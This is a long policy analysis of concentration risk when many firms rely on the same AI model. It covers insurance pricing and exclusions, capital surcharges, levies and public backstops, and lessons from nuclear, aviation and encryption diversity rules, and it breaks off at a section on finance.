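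An insurer that collected only the expected $10 million a year couldn't cover the year when all the firms fail together, so insurers add a margin for risk. If the margin is 20% of the standard deviation of total annual losses, each firm pays $0.12 million a year when failures are independent and $0.30 million when they are shared. Each firm is equally likely to fail in both cases, so the extra $0.18 million is the charge for the risk of simultaneous failure.

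Even $0.30 million may be too little, because the insurer would need 33 years of premiums to pay for one bad year. It could instead work out how much money it must have available to pay all claims in 99.9% of years, and what that money costs. If investors want an extra 6% a year for putting their money at risk, the total premium P, in millions of dollars, is

P = 10 + 0.06(K − P)

where K is the largest total of claims that the insurer must be able to pay. The table applies both methods to 100 firms that divide themselves evenly among independent systems.

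| Number of systems | Claims the insurer must be able to pay | Premium per firm, 20% of standard deviation | Premium per firm, 6% on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $0.30 million | $0.66 million |
| 2 | $500 million | $0.24 million | $0.38 million |
| 4 | $250 million | $0.20 million | $0.24 million |
| 10 | $200 million | $0.16 million | $0.21 million |
| 100 | $50 million | $0.12 million | $0.12 million |

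With the second method, moving from one system to four achieves nearly four-fifths of the saving from moving to 100. But this requires the four systems to fail independently. If a fifth of each system's failures struck all four at once, the chance of losing $1 billion in a year would be 0.2%. The insurer would need the full $1 billion again, and the premium would return to $0.66 million.

### What each user adds to the worst years

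Each user should pay its expected loss plus a charge for what it adds to the sector's tail loss, which is the loss in the rare worst years. Suppose 90 of 100 firms use system A, the other ten each use a separate system, and every firm has an expected loss of $0.1 million a year. The worst 1% of years are those in which A fails. In those years each user of A loses $10 million, while each of the other firms still loses $0.1 million on average. If the charge for tail losses is 6% a year, a user of A should pay 0.1 + 0.06 × 10 = $0.70 million a year, and each of the other firms about $0.11 million. A user of A would therefore save money by switching to a separate system if the extra cost were less than $0.59 million a year.

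Economists developed similar measures for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Marginal expected shortfall is a bank's average loss when the whole banking system does worst, such as on the worst 5% of days. The banks' figures, weighted by size, add up to the system's total, so a regulator can use them to divide a bill among the banks. The $10 million and $0.1 million in the example are marginal expected shortfalls.

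CoVaR starts from value at risk, a loss that the system exceeds only rarely, such as 1% of the time. It compares the system's value at risk when a particular bank is in distress with the figure when that bank is in its normal state. CoVaR is less useful for dividing a bill. If all 100 firms use A, any one firm's failure means the sector loses $1 billion, so every firm gets a score of $1 billion, including firms that could leave without changing the total much. It makes more sense to apply CoVaR to suppliers, by comparing the sector's losses when A is down with its losses when A is working.

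International capital rules score the largest banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other institutions and how hard their services would be to replace, rather than using either measure directly. The banks with the highest scores must hold extra capital of between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

Researchers can estimate both measures for banks from years of daily share prices. There is no such record for AI failures, and a hospital may have no share price. A regulator would have to build the estimate from a register of who uses which model for what. For each critical function, the register would need to list the model and version, the cloud it runs on, the backup, how long switching to the backup takes in tests, and what a day's failure would cost. It would also need to include models built into other companies' products. If 40 firms rent model A directly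 and 35 more use it through vendors, a register of direct contracts would miss almost half of the exposed firms.

Nobody has such a register. Insurers know little about how their customers use AI, according to a 2025 survey of 144 market participants by the Lloyd's Market Association. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a US database of AI incidents modeled on aviation's, which collects pilots' reports of near misses and removes identifying details. An AI version could remove the firm's name but would have to keep the model's to help estimate shared exposure. Even a complete register wouldn't show whether two different models make the same mistakes, so somebody would also have to test them on the same cases. The register would also be valuable to attackers, because it would list the systems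 whose failure would do the most damage.

### Why insurers find shared models hard to price

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for their exposure to many claims from a single event. They usually limit it by spreading their customers across places and industries, so that one hurricane or one recession doesn't hit them all. This doesn't protect insurers against the failure of a shared AI model, because a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Singapore can depend on the same one.

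*Ready or Not*, a report from the reinsurance arm of the broker Lockton, advises insurers to measure how many of their customers depend on the same models, as well as how well each customer manages its own risks (quoted in Si, 2026, *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*). A customer's past losses are a poor guide to the risk of simultaneous failure, because a firm with no past losses can still be one of thousands that fail on the same day. Lockton's reinsurance arm published the report in February 2026 with Armilla, a company that sells AI insurance with backing from Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*).

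Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) assessed generative AI against nine criteria that insurers have used since 1982 to judge whether they can cover a risk. They wrote their report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three criteria outright and met only one comfortably, though Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective. The largest possible loss was a problem because one fault could hit many customers and several kinds of policy at once. Another problem was that customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. In a survey of 600 people involved in buying business insurance, demand was strongest at firms that had already suffered severe AI failures, so an insurer that charges everyone the same may attract the worst risks.

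In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what a contract would pay. They judged that insurers can cover an AI system's false statements or its gradual loss of accuracy, but not dependence on one foundation model, because the losses aren't independent, they have no clear upper limit, and a premium high enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. No product in the comparison covered the combined losses of many customers from one model's failure.

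An insurer can limit its total losses by capping the payout on each policy. If it sells 1,000 policies that each pay at most $25 million, it can't owe more than $25 billion. But customers bear any losses above the cap, and $25 billion may be more than the insurer can pay.

In June 2026, Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, argued that benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how it fails, or whether it fails for many customers at once (reported in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Insurers then charge extra for the uncertainty. Models available only to selected partners, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are even harder to price because outsiders can't test them. The broker also warned that without better tests, insurers may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. They would then offer the best terms to users of the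 most popular models, which would encourage the concentration they fear.

Not everyone in the industry agrees. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that the broker Guy Carpenter found AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that usually worries catastrophe modelers, though it is likely to make cyber losses more frequent and severe. According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures told the Financial Times the warnings were part of a campaign to sell new policies.

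That suspicion is reasonable, because Armilla gains when firms think their existing policies don't cover AI, and brokers earn money by arranging new cover. But a company that wants to sell AI insurance gains little from saying that the largest AI losses are very hard to insure, which makes that part of the warnings more credible.

### Exclusions and the cover on sale in 2026

Most of the industry has responded by limiting what it covers, according to CSIS. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from US general liability policies became available in January 2026. More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers may never use them, and AIG got permission but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. W. R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim that involved the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer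 could lose its cover because somebody accused it of using AI.

Other policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that this "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Their report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and its contributors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the figure is roughly right, insurers have already taken on a large accumulation risk without charging for it.

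Firms can also buy dedicated AI cover, but the limits are low. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AXA XL covers companies that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use another company's service, such as ChatGPT, so it excludes the customers most likely to fail together.

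Insurance coverage may also have little to do with the failures that occur. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents, none of which involved a model's gradual loss of accuracy, although seven insurance products covered it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products covered it. Public reports probably miss many cases of gradual decline, since small monthly losses of accuracy rarely make the news.

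A customer can't expect to recover much from the supplier either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other developers' terms are similar.

### The CrowdStrike outage as a yardstick

The faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled about 8.5 million devices in July 2024 gives some idea of what a shared failure costs. Gorelick (2024) reported that the disruption lasted for days.

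Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. The average loss of $44 million must cover only the companies affected, which implies that there were about 120 of them. Parametrix, which sells insurance services for this kind of outage, expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many policies had large deductibles and low limits. Zywave's *Modelers predict insured losses of $400M to $1.5B for CrowdStrike outage* reports a wider range from the modelling firm CyberCube. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, which is about 1% of the Fortune 500 companies' estimated loss.

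The same fault cost the average manufacturer $6 million and the average airline $143 million. A charge for shared exposure should therefore depend on what a firm uses a system for. A register that recorded only the number of users would be badly misleading.

The outage is much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it might be the worst loss in 20 years of cyber insurance. If it was the only event of its size in that time, the average cost to the Fortune 500 was $270 million a year. But one event in 20 years is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from once in about 800 years to once in less than four, so the average loss could be anything from $7 million to $1.5 billion a year.

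An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 may have been a second such event. Rosanes cites industry estimates that put its cost at $5 billion to $15 billion. If the figures are comparable, two of the largest shared failures in 20 years came within 16 months of each other, and older data may understate the present risk.

Both events were sudden losses of service, so they are little help in estimating what it would cost if many firms' AI systems made the same mistake for a year before anyone noticed.

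### Premiums and capital surcharges

Insurance premiums, capital surcharges, levies and public backstops all affect how much a firm pays for using a popular system. The table shows how much more each of the 100 firms would pay per year if they all shared one system than if each had its own. The sizes of the surcharge, levy and backstop are illustrative.

| Measure | Extra yearly cost of sharing, per firm |
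|---|---|
| Insurance for the whole loss | $0.54 million |
| Insurance for 15% of the loss | $0.08 million |
| Surcharge of $10 million in extra capital | $0.60 million |
| Levy of $2,000 for each user of the same system | $0.20 million |
| Insurance for the whole loss, with a free public backstop above $500 million | $0.21 million |

Insurance gives firms a reason to choose less common systems only if insurers charge different prices for different systems. This incentive is weak when policies cover as little of the loss as they did in the CrowdStrike outage. It can also disappear when insurers spread the risk widely. If each of the 100 firms buys cover from a different insurer, and each insurer has thousands of unrelated customers, no insurer would lose much if system A failed. The premium can then fall close to the average loss of $0.1 million, but a failure would still stop all 100 firms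 on the same day, and patients or bank customers would lose the service.

Experience with cyber insurance is another reason for doubt. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and coverage and had done little to make customers more secure. When probabilities are unknown, an insurer can add a large margin to the premium or refuse to sell. If the margin is the same for every AI system, it discourages firms from using AI but gives them no reason to choose one system over another.

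A capital surcharge would require a firm to keep more of its own money in reserve if it depended on a widely used system. The surcharge has to depend on how many other firms use the system. Each firm is equally likely to fail with a shared system or a separate one, so an ordinary capital requirement would be the same for both. For example, a regulator might require any firm whose main system serves over 30% of the sector to hold an extra $10 million. At 6% a year, that would cost the firm $600,000 annually.

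The regulator could set such a surcharge without knowing how often the system fails, much as bank regulators base surcharges on a bank's size and complexity. However, it would work best for banks and insurers, which already have to hold capital, unlike most hospitals. Extra capital also helps a firm pay its bills but doesn't restore a service. If the regulator exempted one system because it seemed especially safe, the surcharge could lead every firm to adopt it, and all of them would be affected if the regulator was wrong.

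### Levies and public backstops

A levy on shared exposure would charge firms for harm to people outside the firm. Suppose that when a system with *n* users fails, it costs the public $0.1 million × *n*², on top of the firms' own losses. The public cost is $1 billion if all 100 firms use the system and $250 million if 50 do. Each additional user adds about $0.2 million × *n* to the public cost. If the system has a 1% chance of failing each year, the annual levy should be about $2,000 × *n* per user. A firm that shares its system with 89 others would pay $180,000, and one that shares with nine would pay $20,000.

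If the true chance of failure is 0.1% or 10%, these amounts are ten times too high or too low, respectively. The levy still makes the more widely used system more expensive, so it encourages firms to use others even when its size is wrong. But firms may pay it and keep using the same system. If a failure that hits everyone would be disastrous, a direct limit on each system's share gives a more certain result.

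The levy has other weaknesses. If a system is popular because it fails half as often as its rivals, a levy based only on the number of users can push firms towards worse systems. The levy also has to be based on the combined users of all systems that fail together. A levy on each product name would reward companies for selling the same foundation model under several names, and even a levy on each model would not account for rival models that make the same mistakes.

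A public backstop is a government promise to pay losses above some threshold. Governments have made such promises when insurers wouldn't cover the worst cases alone, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. CSIS recommends preparing a layered backstop for AI, modelled on the nuclear scheme. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund pays the next tens of billions before the government pays anything.

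A government backstop can bring insurers back into a market, but a free one gives firms less reason to avoid a popular system. In the example, if the government pays all losses above $500 million, the premium for firms that share one system falls from $0.66 million to $0.33 million. Firms with separate systems still pay $0.12 million, because their losses never come near the threshold. The backstop therefore removes about three-fifths of the extra premium for sharing a system. CSIS notes that Trout and colleagues criticise the US terrorism scheme for operating as a subsidy.

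Charging the industry after a failure, as the nuclear scheme does, solves only part of this problem. If every firm pays equally, those that chose separate systems pay for those that didn't. If only the failed system's users pay, firms have a reason to avoid that system, but its users must pay just after suffering a large loss.

A backstop depends least of the four measures on knowing the probabilities, since the government can pay whatever the loss turns out to be. The newsletter AI Frontiers points to the US terrorism scheme as a way to share risks that past data can't measure. But somebody still has to decide which events qualify. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of claims, and they didn't settle until January 2024. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance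 what kind of failure and size of loss qualify, and who certifies them.

Investors could take on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest but let the issuer keep the investors' money if a defined event happens. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has found a good trigger for AI, because an event that is easy to measure may not match the losses. A bond triggered by any suspension of more than ten days would have paid out in June 2026, when the damage was probably small, but would pay nothing if every lender's model wrongly rejected the same borrowers for a year.

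## Diversity rules in nuclear plants, aircraft and encryption, and what an AI rule could copy

Firms can pay a surcharge on a popular system and carry on as before, but a diversity requirement removes that choice. Someone then has to specify how different the second system must be and how a firm can prove it. Nuclear regulators, aircraft makers and the agency that sets US encryption standards have each had to do this, and they arrived at different rules.

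### Backups for digital safety systems in nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when instruments detect something dangerous. The system has several redundant channels, so that one broken part can't disable it. When plants replace analog equipment with computers, every channel may run the same software, and a single design error can then disable them all.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a policy on diversity in digital safety systems since 1993. A plant operator that wants to install such a system must assume that a hidden design error disables it, then check whether the plant could still cope with each accident in its safety analysis. Under the original policy, if the error could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a diverse backup. Operators could use realistic assumptions in this check instead of worst-case ones, because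 NRC staff regarded such failures as "possible but unlikely", according to Benner and Arndt in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*.

The backup can be much simpler than the main system. NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* lets the backup perform a different function that deals with the same danger. The backup can use lower-grade equipment if it is reliable enough, and a person can operate it by hand if there is time. But the company operating the plant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable both systems. The control room also needs separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions.

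The effort required depends on how serious a failure would be. Under NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance staff use to review applications, the system that shuts down the reactor needs a more rigorous analysis than a chiller that cools the control room. If a minor system connects to a more important one, reviewers apply the stricter standard to both.

An operator can also build the diversity into the digital system itself, if it meets five conditions:

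- Each diverse part can perform the safety function alone.
- The parts don't rely on common components and aren't vulnerable to the same failures.
- They don't share power supplies, memory, communications or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all.
- Each part works in the conditions in which the plant would need it.
- Staff check regularly that each part still works.

Reviewers must consider false actions as well as failures to act. If emergency cooling starts only partly but the instruments report success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if it hadn't started at all. An AI system that presents a wrong answer with high confidence creates the same difficulty.

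The guidance also accepts testing instead of diversity, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is feasible only for very simple devices. Even a picture of 100 black or white dots has 2^100 possible versions, about 1.3 × 10^30, so no AI system that reads scans could meet this standard.

### Why the NRC accepted alternatives

The nuclear industry opposed mandatory backups partly because of their cost. Campbell (2022), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, said in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* that diverse systems added equipment, engineering and maintenance costs that discouraged plants from replacing obsolete controls. Campbell gave no dollar figures.

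The published cost figures cover whole projects and don't show how much was spent on diversity. One protection system upgrade in the 2000s took more than ten years and cost over $200 million, nearly 10% of the reactor unit's original construction cost, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024). A newer project at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania costs $167 million (World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*).

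The argument about delay is stronger. *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Thomas and Scarola, 2018) found that the difficulty of dealing with common-cause failure had led some operators to postpone upgrades and maintain their old equipment at high cost, even as spare parts and suppliers disappeared. Campbell reported that digital turbine and feedwater controls at one utility had cut the related emergency shutdowns by 74% to 95%. Those weren't protection systems, but the figures suggest what plants lose by waiting. An AI rule could similarly lead a hospital to keep an outdated model because replacing it would mean proving independence again.

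In August 2022 the NRC's executive director asked the commissioners to let operators use risk assessments to show that they didn't need an automatic backup (Dorman 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners agreed in May 2023. An operator can now omit the backup by showing that other measures would prevent or limit a common-cause failure, or that the failure would add little to the plant's overall risk, with stronger evidence required when the risk is greater. An operator that can show neither must still provide a backup.

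The commissioners allowed more flexibility on manual controls than their staff had proposed. The industry wanted flexibility there too, but the staff thought it impractical because operators without separate controls couldn't step in by hand. The final policy lets applicants propose an alternative if their plant design is equally safe.

However, the staff refused to accept claims that good design had made a common-cause failure very unlikely. Dorman explained that there was too little experience to estimate such probabilities with confidence. Operators must assume a pessimistic value and calculate how much it would add to the plant's risk.

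A hospital could do the same for two AI systems, since they can't both fail on a scan more often than the better one does. If the better system fails on one scan in 100, the hospital can assume that, at worst, both fail on one in 100. If it can tolerate that rate, it doesn't need to prove that the systems fail independently. Otherwise, it has to measure how often they fail together.

### The shared part at Limerick

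Constellation wanted to replace several analog safety systems at its Limerick nuclear plant with a single digital one. The new system and its separate backup both depended on the same kind of interface module, according to NRC's *Options Available to Constellation to Address the Limerick Proposed Plant Protection System* (2025). Constellation first claimed that the module was diverse enough internally. It then planned to drop that claim and rely on testing, but its additional tests covered the module's logic without the hardware the logic would run on.

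In July 2025 NRC staff listed nine ways to resolve the problem. For example, Constellation could test the logic and hardware together, redesign the backup so that it didn't need the module (as at the Vogtle plant in Georgia), keep hardwired manual controls, or use the new risk-based approach. NRC (2026) announced in January that it had approved the upgrade, the first of its kind at an operating US plant, but didn't say which solution the company had chosen.

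The reviewers found the weakness at Limerick by tracing what its two systems both depended on. Just counting the systems would have missed it. An AI regulator would need the authority and staff to trace such dependencies.

US nuclear policy is still becoming more flexible. In November 2026 the NRC proposed new guidance clarifying that operators can sometimes replace even the main protection system with a digital one without prior approval. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the agency thought the old wording wrongly implied this wasn't allowed.

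### Airbus and Boeing flight computers

Airbus relies on different software as well as different hardware. On its computer-controlled airliners, each flight computer has one channel that issues commands and another that monitors them. Different teams wrote the two channels' software in different programming languages, according to *Software Engineering Case Studies* (Sommerville, 2004). If the channels disagree or produce their results at different times, another computer takes over.

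The Airbus system also has two types of computer, primary and secondary, with processors from different manufacturers and software from different teams. *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture* describes five computers, any one of which can run the control software. The secondary computers have simpler programs that provide only the critical functions. Traverse (2003), an Airbus engineer, presented the two types as a way to tolerate design errors that remained despite the company's best efforts to avoid them.

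The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers, each with three processors of different makes. But the processors all appear to run the same program. In *Ada / Boeing 777*, an online post written from memory, Garlington (1996) said that Boeing used one set of source code and three compilers, the tools that turn source code into instructions for a particular processor. The post was a reply to someone who understood from press reports that the 777's systems were identical.

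Boeing originally planned for separate teams to write different software. It is usually said to have dropped the plan because the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that their work was no longer independent. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), Boeing abandoned a "conservative development strategy" as it rushed to meet its delivery deadline. That strategy was probably the plan for separate teams. The final software still arrived 11 months late.

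The 777's design protects against faults in a processor or compiler, but a mistake in the source code would affect every processor. Airbus's design also gives some protection against source-code mistakes, but none against errors in the written requirements. Both designs have flown for decades, but the aircraft differ in so many other ways that their safety records can't show which approach is better. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, by Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, surveys civil aircraft programmes and finds no preferred method of protection. It also describes how the same software error disabled both of the Ariane 5 rocket's identical navigation units.

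An AI rule that copied Boeing's approach would let a hospital run the same model on two makes of chip, which would not protect against the model's mistakes. The simpler secondary computer is a more useful idea. A hospital's backup might only pick out urgent scans. It would be cheaper and easier to test than a full second system.

### A spare encryption standard

ML-KEM is a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted it in 2024 to replace methods that a future quantum computer could break. Its security depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The problem involves structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. If somebody found a fast way to solve it, every user would be exposed, even if their software came from different companies.

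In March 2025 NIST chose a backup to ML-KEM called HQC, which relies on the difficulty of decoding messages that contain deliberate errors. HQC needs roughly four to seven times as much data as ML-KEM to set up a key. NIST told organisations to keep adopting ML-KEM and expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published new results about lattices, which one of its Claude models had found, including a much faster quantum method for solving certain structured-lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the method doesn't break ML-KEM but expected the attack to improve. NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

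These results strengthen the case for a backup, although nobody has needed it yet. An attack on closely related problems makes it more likely that somebody will eventually break ML-KEM. Waiting until then to prepare a backup would leave users without a replacement for years, because HQC will have taken about two years from selection to finished standard, and software makers will then need time to add it.

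A backup based on different mathematics can still be insecure. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate alongside HQC, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The AI methods used to find the lattice attack might also help find one on HQC, and a more capable attacker would then be the common cause of both failures.

Switching to HQC after a break also wouldn't protect messages an eavesdropper had already recorded. Some software combines keys from two methods, so an attacker has to break both. This protects users without anyone having to notice a failure or switch systems. AI answers can't be combined this way, because when two systems read a scan differently, nothing in the readings shows which is right.

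### Who must comply, and what must differ

Nuclear rules place the duty to provide diversity on the plant operator, and aviation rules place it on the manufacturer, while for encryption the state prepared the alternative itself. An AI rule would probably have to bind several parties. A hospital can keep a standby system ready, but it can't know which foundation model is inside a product unless the vendor has to disclose it. If 100 hospitals must each have two systems, they may all choose the same two, and only a regulator or ministry can limit how much of the sector depends on any one system.

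The nuclear policy asks whether one failure could disable both systems, instead of listing the parts that must differ. An AI rule could likewise name the events that the second system must withstand:

| Event | What must differ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud region fails | Data centre and network | The standby works with the main cloud disconnected |
| A government bans one supplier | Developer of the foundation model | Vendors disclose which model they use |
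| A model update is faulty | Model version or update date | Update records for both systems |
| The main model misreads certain scans | Training data or method, or a human reader | Few joint failures on hidden test cases |
| The hospital's written rules contain a mistake | Source of the rules | Someone who didn't write the rules checks them |

Buyers of AI could easily overlook the last row. Campbell cites research that found errors in system requirements were the leading contributor to the nuclear plant events studied. Two systems built to the same wrong requirement can both pass their tests.

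### Testing for independence

Nuclear engineers have a method for scoring how different two designs are, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns reviewers not to rely on it alone because nobody has benchmarked it. The NRC research behind the method also gives no guidance on whether a plant needs diversity. A similar score for AI might give points for a different developer, architecture or country of origin, even though some models from different developers make nearly identical errors.

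The regulator can often measure AI systems' joint failures directly. Suppose the rule is that two systems may fail together on at most one scan in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a pair meets this limit, a tester needs about 30,000 scans with no joint failures. But a pair that fails together on one scan in 20,000, half the limit, would pass this test 22% of the time. A test that allows up to ten joint failures in 170,000 scans gives the same confidence, and that pair would pass it 76% of the time.

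Few hospitals have that many scans with known correct readings, so it makes sense for the regulator or a group of hospitals to test each pair once on everyone's behalf. The regulator should repeat the test after major updates and keep the cases secret, because suppliers may otherwise train their models on them.

No practical test is large enough for rarer failures. For this reason, nuclear regulators in several countries pool their records of common-cause failures, as *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes. Until AI regulators have such records, they could follow the NRC's example by assuming both systems fail and asking whether the hospital would still cope.

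### Rehearsals and waivers

The NRC's guidance is stricter about some standby equipment than about equipment in constant use. Ordinary control systems that run all the time can serve as a backup without meeting extra quality standards, but an operator must show that a normally idle system will work. If the backup is a person, the operator must show that they can act reliably and in time.

An AI rule could set a schedule for practising the switch. To be 95% confident that switching works at least 80% of the time, as the earlier hospital example assumed, a hospital needs 14 successful rehearsals in a row. That takes 14 months if it practises monthly and three and a half years if it practises quarterly. To be equally confident of 90% reliability, it needs 29 successful rehearsals in a row. Some rehearsals should involve many hospitals at once, to test the supplier's capacity.

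Waivers make sense where a failure would do little harm. Losing the slats and flaps on an A310, for example, only gives the crew more work (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). A hospital might get a waiver if staff can read the urgent scans themselves, or if the only available second system is so inaccurate that using it would do more harm than good. As in the nuclear policy, the hospital should have to prove its case.

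Waivers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Suppose 60 hospitals use the same AI system, and each gets a waiver because neighbouring hospitals could take its patients if the system failed. If the neighbours can take patients from only 25 hospitals, they couldn't help all 60 at once. The regulator therefore needs to count the waivers for each shared system and, in this case, stop at 25. Waivers should also expire, because staff may lose the skills to work without the AI, and the AI may take on more work.

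### Counting suppliers or measuring joint failures

The simplest rule would require two suppliers. An inspector can check this from the contracts, and having two suppliers helps when a government bans one or one goes bankrupt. A limit on how often the systems fail together is harder to check but deals directly with wrong answers. Firms can meet either rule on paper without becoming much safer.

| Rule | How to meet it on paper | What would catch it |
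|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers | Buy the same foundation model through two vendors | Disclosure of the underlying model |
| Two suppliers | Sign a second contract but never connect the system | An unannounced switch |
| Two suppliers | Run both systems through one fragile component | A review of everything they share |
| Limit on joint failures | Fill the test with easy cases | Hidden cases chosen by the regulator |
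| Limit on joint failures | Test one version and use another | A new test after each major update |
| Limit on error correlation | Make the second system worse | A limit on joint failures instead |

Adding easy cases to a test set can greatly lower the measured rate of joint failure. In the earlier scan example, 10% of scans are hard for both systems, and the two fail together on about one scan in 1,200, which would break a limit of one in 2,000. If the supplier chooses a test set in which only 5% of scans are hard, the rate falls to about one in 2,400 and the same two systems pass.

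A limit on error correlation is even easier to defeat. The correlation in that example is about 0.07. Suppose the supplier makes the second system misread a random 5% of the scans it would have read correctly. The correlation falls to 0.03 because the second system now makes many more mistakes that the first doesn't share, but joint failures rise from 83 to 129 per 100,000 scans.

A limit on joint failures also has a gap, because a standby can meet it and still depend on the main system's supplier. If the main system fails on only one scan in 10,000, an identical copy meets a limit of one in 10,000. Wrong answers that rare are acceptable, but the copy is useless if the supplier withdraws the model. A rule meant to cover both dangers therefore needs a limit on measured joint errors and a separate requirement that the standby keep working when the main supplier is gone.

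### Requiring a second system or buying one

A government can require hospitals to get a second system, or buy one itself and let them all use it. A mandate costs the government little and can work quickly if suitable systems are already on sale. But hospitals will tend to buy the cheapest system that satisfies the wording, and small hospitals will find the fixed costs hardest to bear. A mandate also can't give hospitals a better choice if every product on the market misreads the same scans.

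Public purchasing spreads the fixed costs. If 100 hospitals each spend $300,000 validating a second system, the total is $30 million. If the government validates one system for $300,000 and each hospital spends $50,000 on local checks, the total is $5.3 million. The government can also ask for a kind of diversity the market doesn't supply, such as separate training data, and pay for its development through push funding.

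The government could choose badly. NIST selected its encryption standards through an open process in which outside researchers spent years trying to break the candidates, and they broke one of them, SIKE, before anyone had to rely on it. A health ministry could similarly offer to pay researchers for each scan they find on which both its proposed backup and the leading commercial system fail.

A publicly funded system can also go unused. NIST can finish the HQC standard, but it protects nobody until software makers add it to their products. Hospitals would likewise have to connect the public system, maintain it and practise switching to it, so the government would still need a small mandate requiring them to do this. If all 100 hospitals use the same backup, the government must also pay for enough computing capacity to serve them all at once.

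A mandate to keep a standby is probably enough for outages and bans, since several companies already sell competing models. The government may have to pay for a different system to address shared errors before it can reasonably require hospitals to use one. In the meantime, it could waive the limit on joint failures for hospitals, with the waivers expiring a fixed time after the publicly funded system passes its tests.

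## Which uses of AI justify a requirement

A government that can write a workable diversity rule still has to decide where to apply it. Trading firms, power companies and benefits offices may all depend on a single AI system, but a second system would help some of them far more than others.

### Five tests

| Test | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous loss | Is it much worse for all users to fail at once than at different times? | Each organisation can decide for itself |
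| Speed | Does serious harm come before anyone can notice and repair the fault? | Fast repair is enough |
| People | Is the urgent work too much for people to do without AI? | Require staff who can take over |
| Independent systems | Is there a second system that rarely fails in the same way? | Fund one, or use another kind of check |
| Who pays | Do people other than the users bear much of the loss? | Users already have a reason to buy a backup |

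The case for requiring users to run a second AI system is strongest when the answers to all five questions are yes. If any answer is no, another measure usually deals with the risk better, though the risk may still be large.

The speed test compares the time before serious harm with the time needed to notice and repair a fault. If staff notice a fault within an hour and repair it within a day, and patients can safely wait a week, a second system adds little. Slow harm can still meet the test if nobody notices it. If a lending model wrongly rejects borrowers for two years, for example, much of the harm happens before anyone starts a repair.

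Whether people can take over depends on how much of the work is urgent. A hospital with 500 scans a day, 20 of them urgent, can cope if its staff can read 60 without AI. A bank that screens a million payments a day can't rely on its staff this way. Fifty people who each check one payment every two minutes get through 12,000 in an eight-hour shift, or 1.2% of the total.

Users who bear the whole loss themselves can already use the break-even rule to decide when to buy a standby. A legal requirement is mainly for cases where patients, customers or the public would bear the loss.

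Outages and wrong answers need separate assessments, because a sector can be well protected against one and badly exposed to the other.

### Finance

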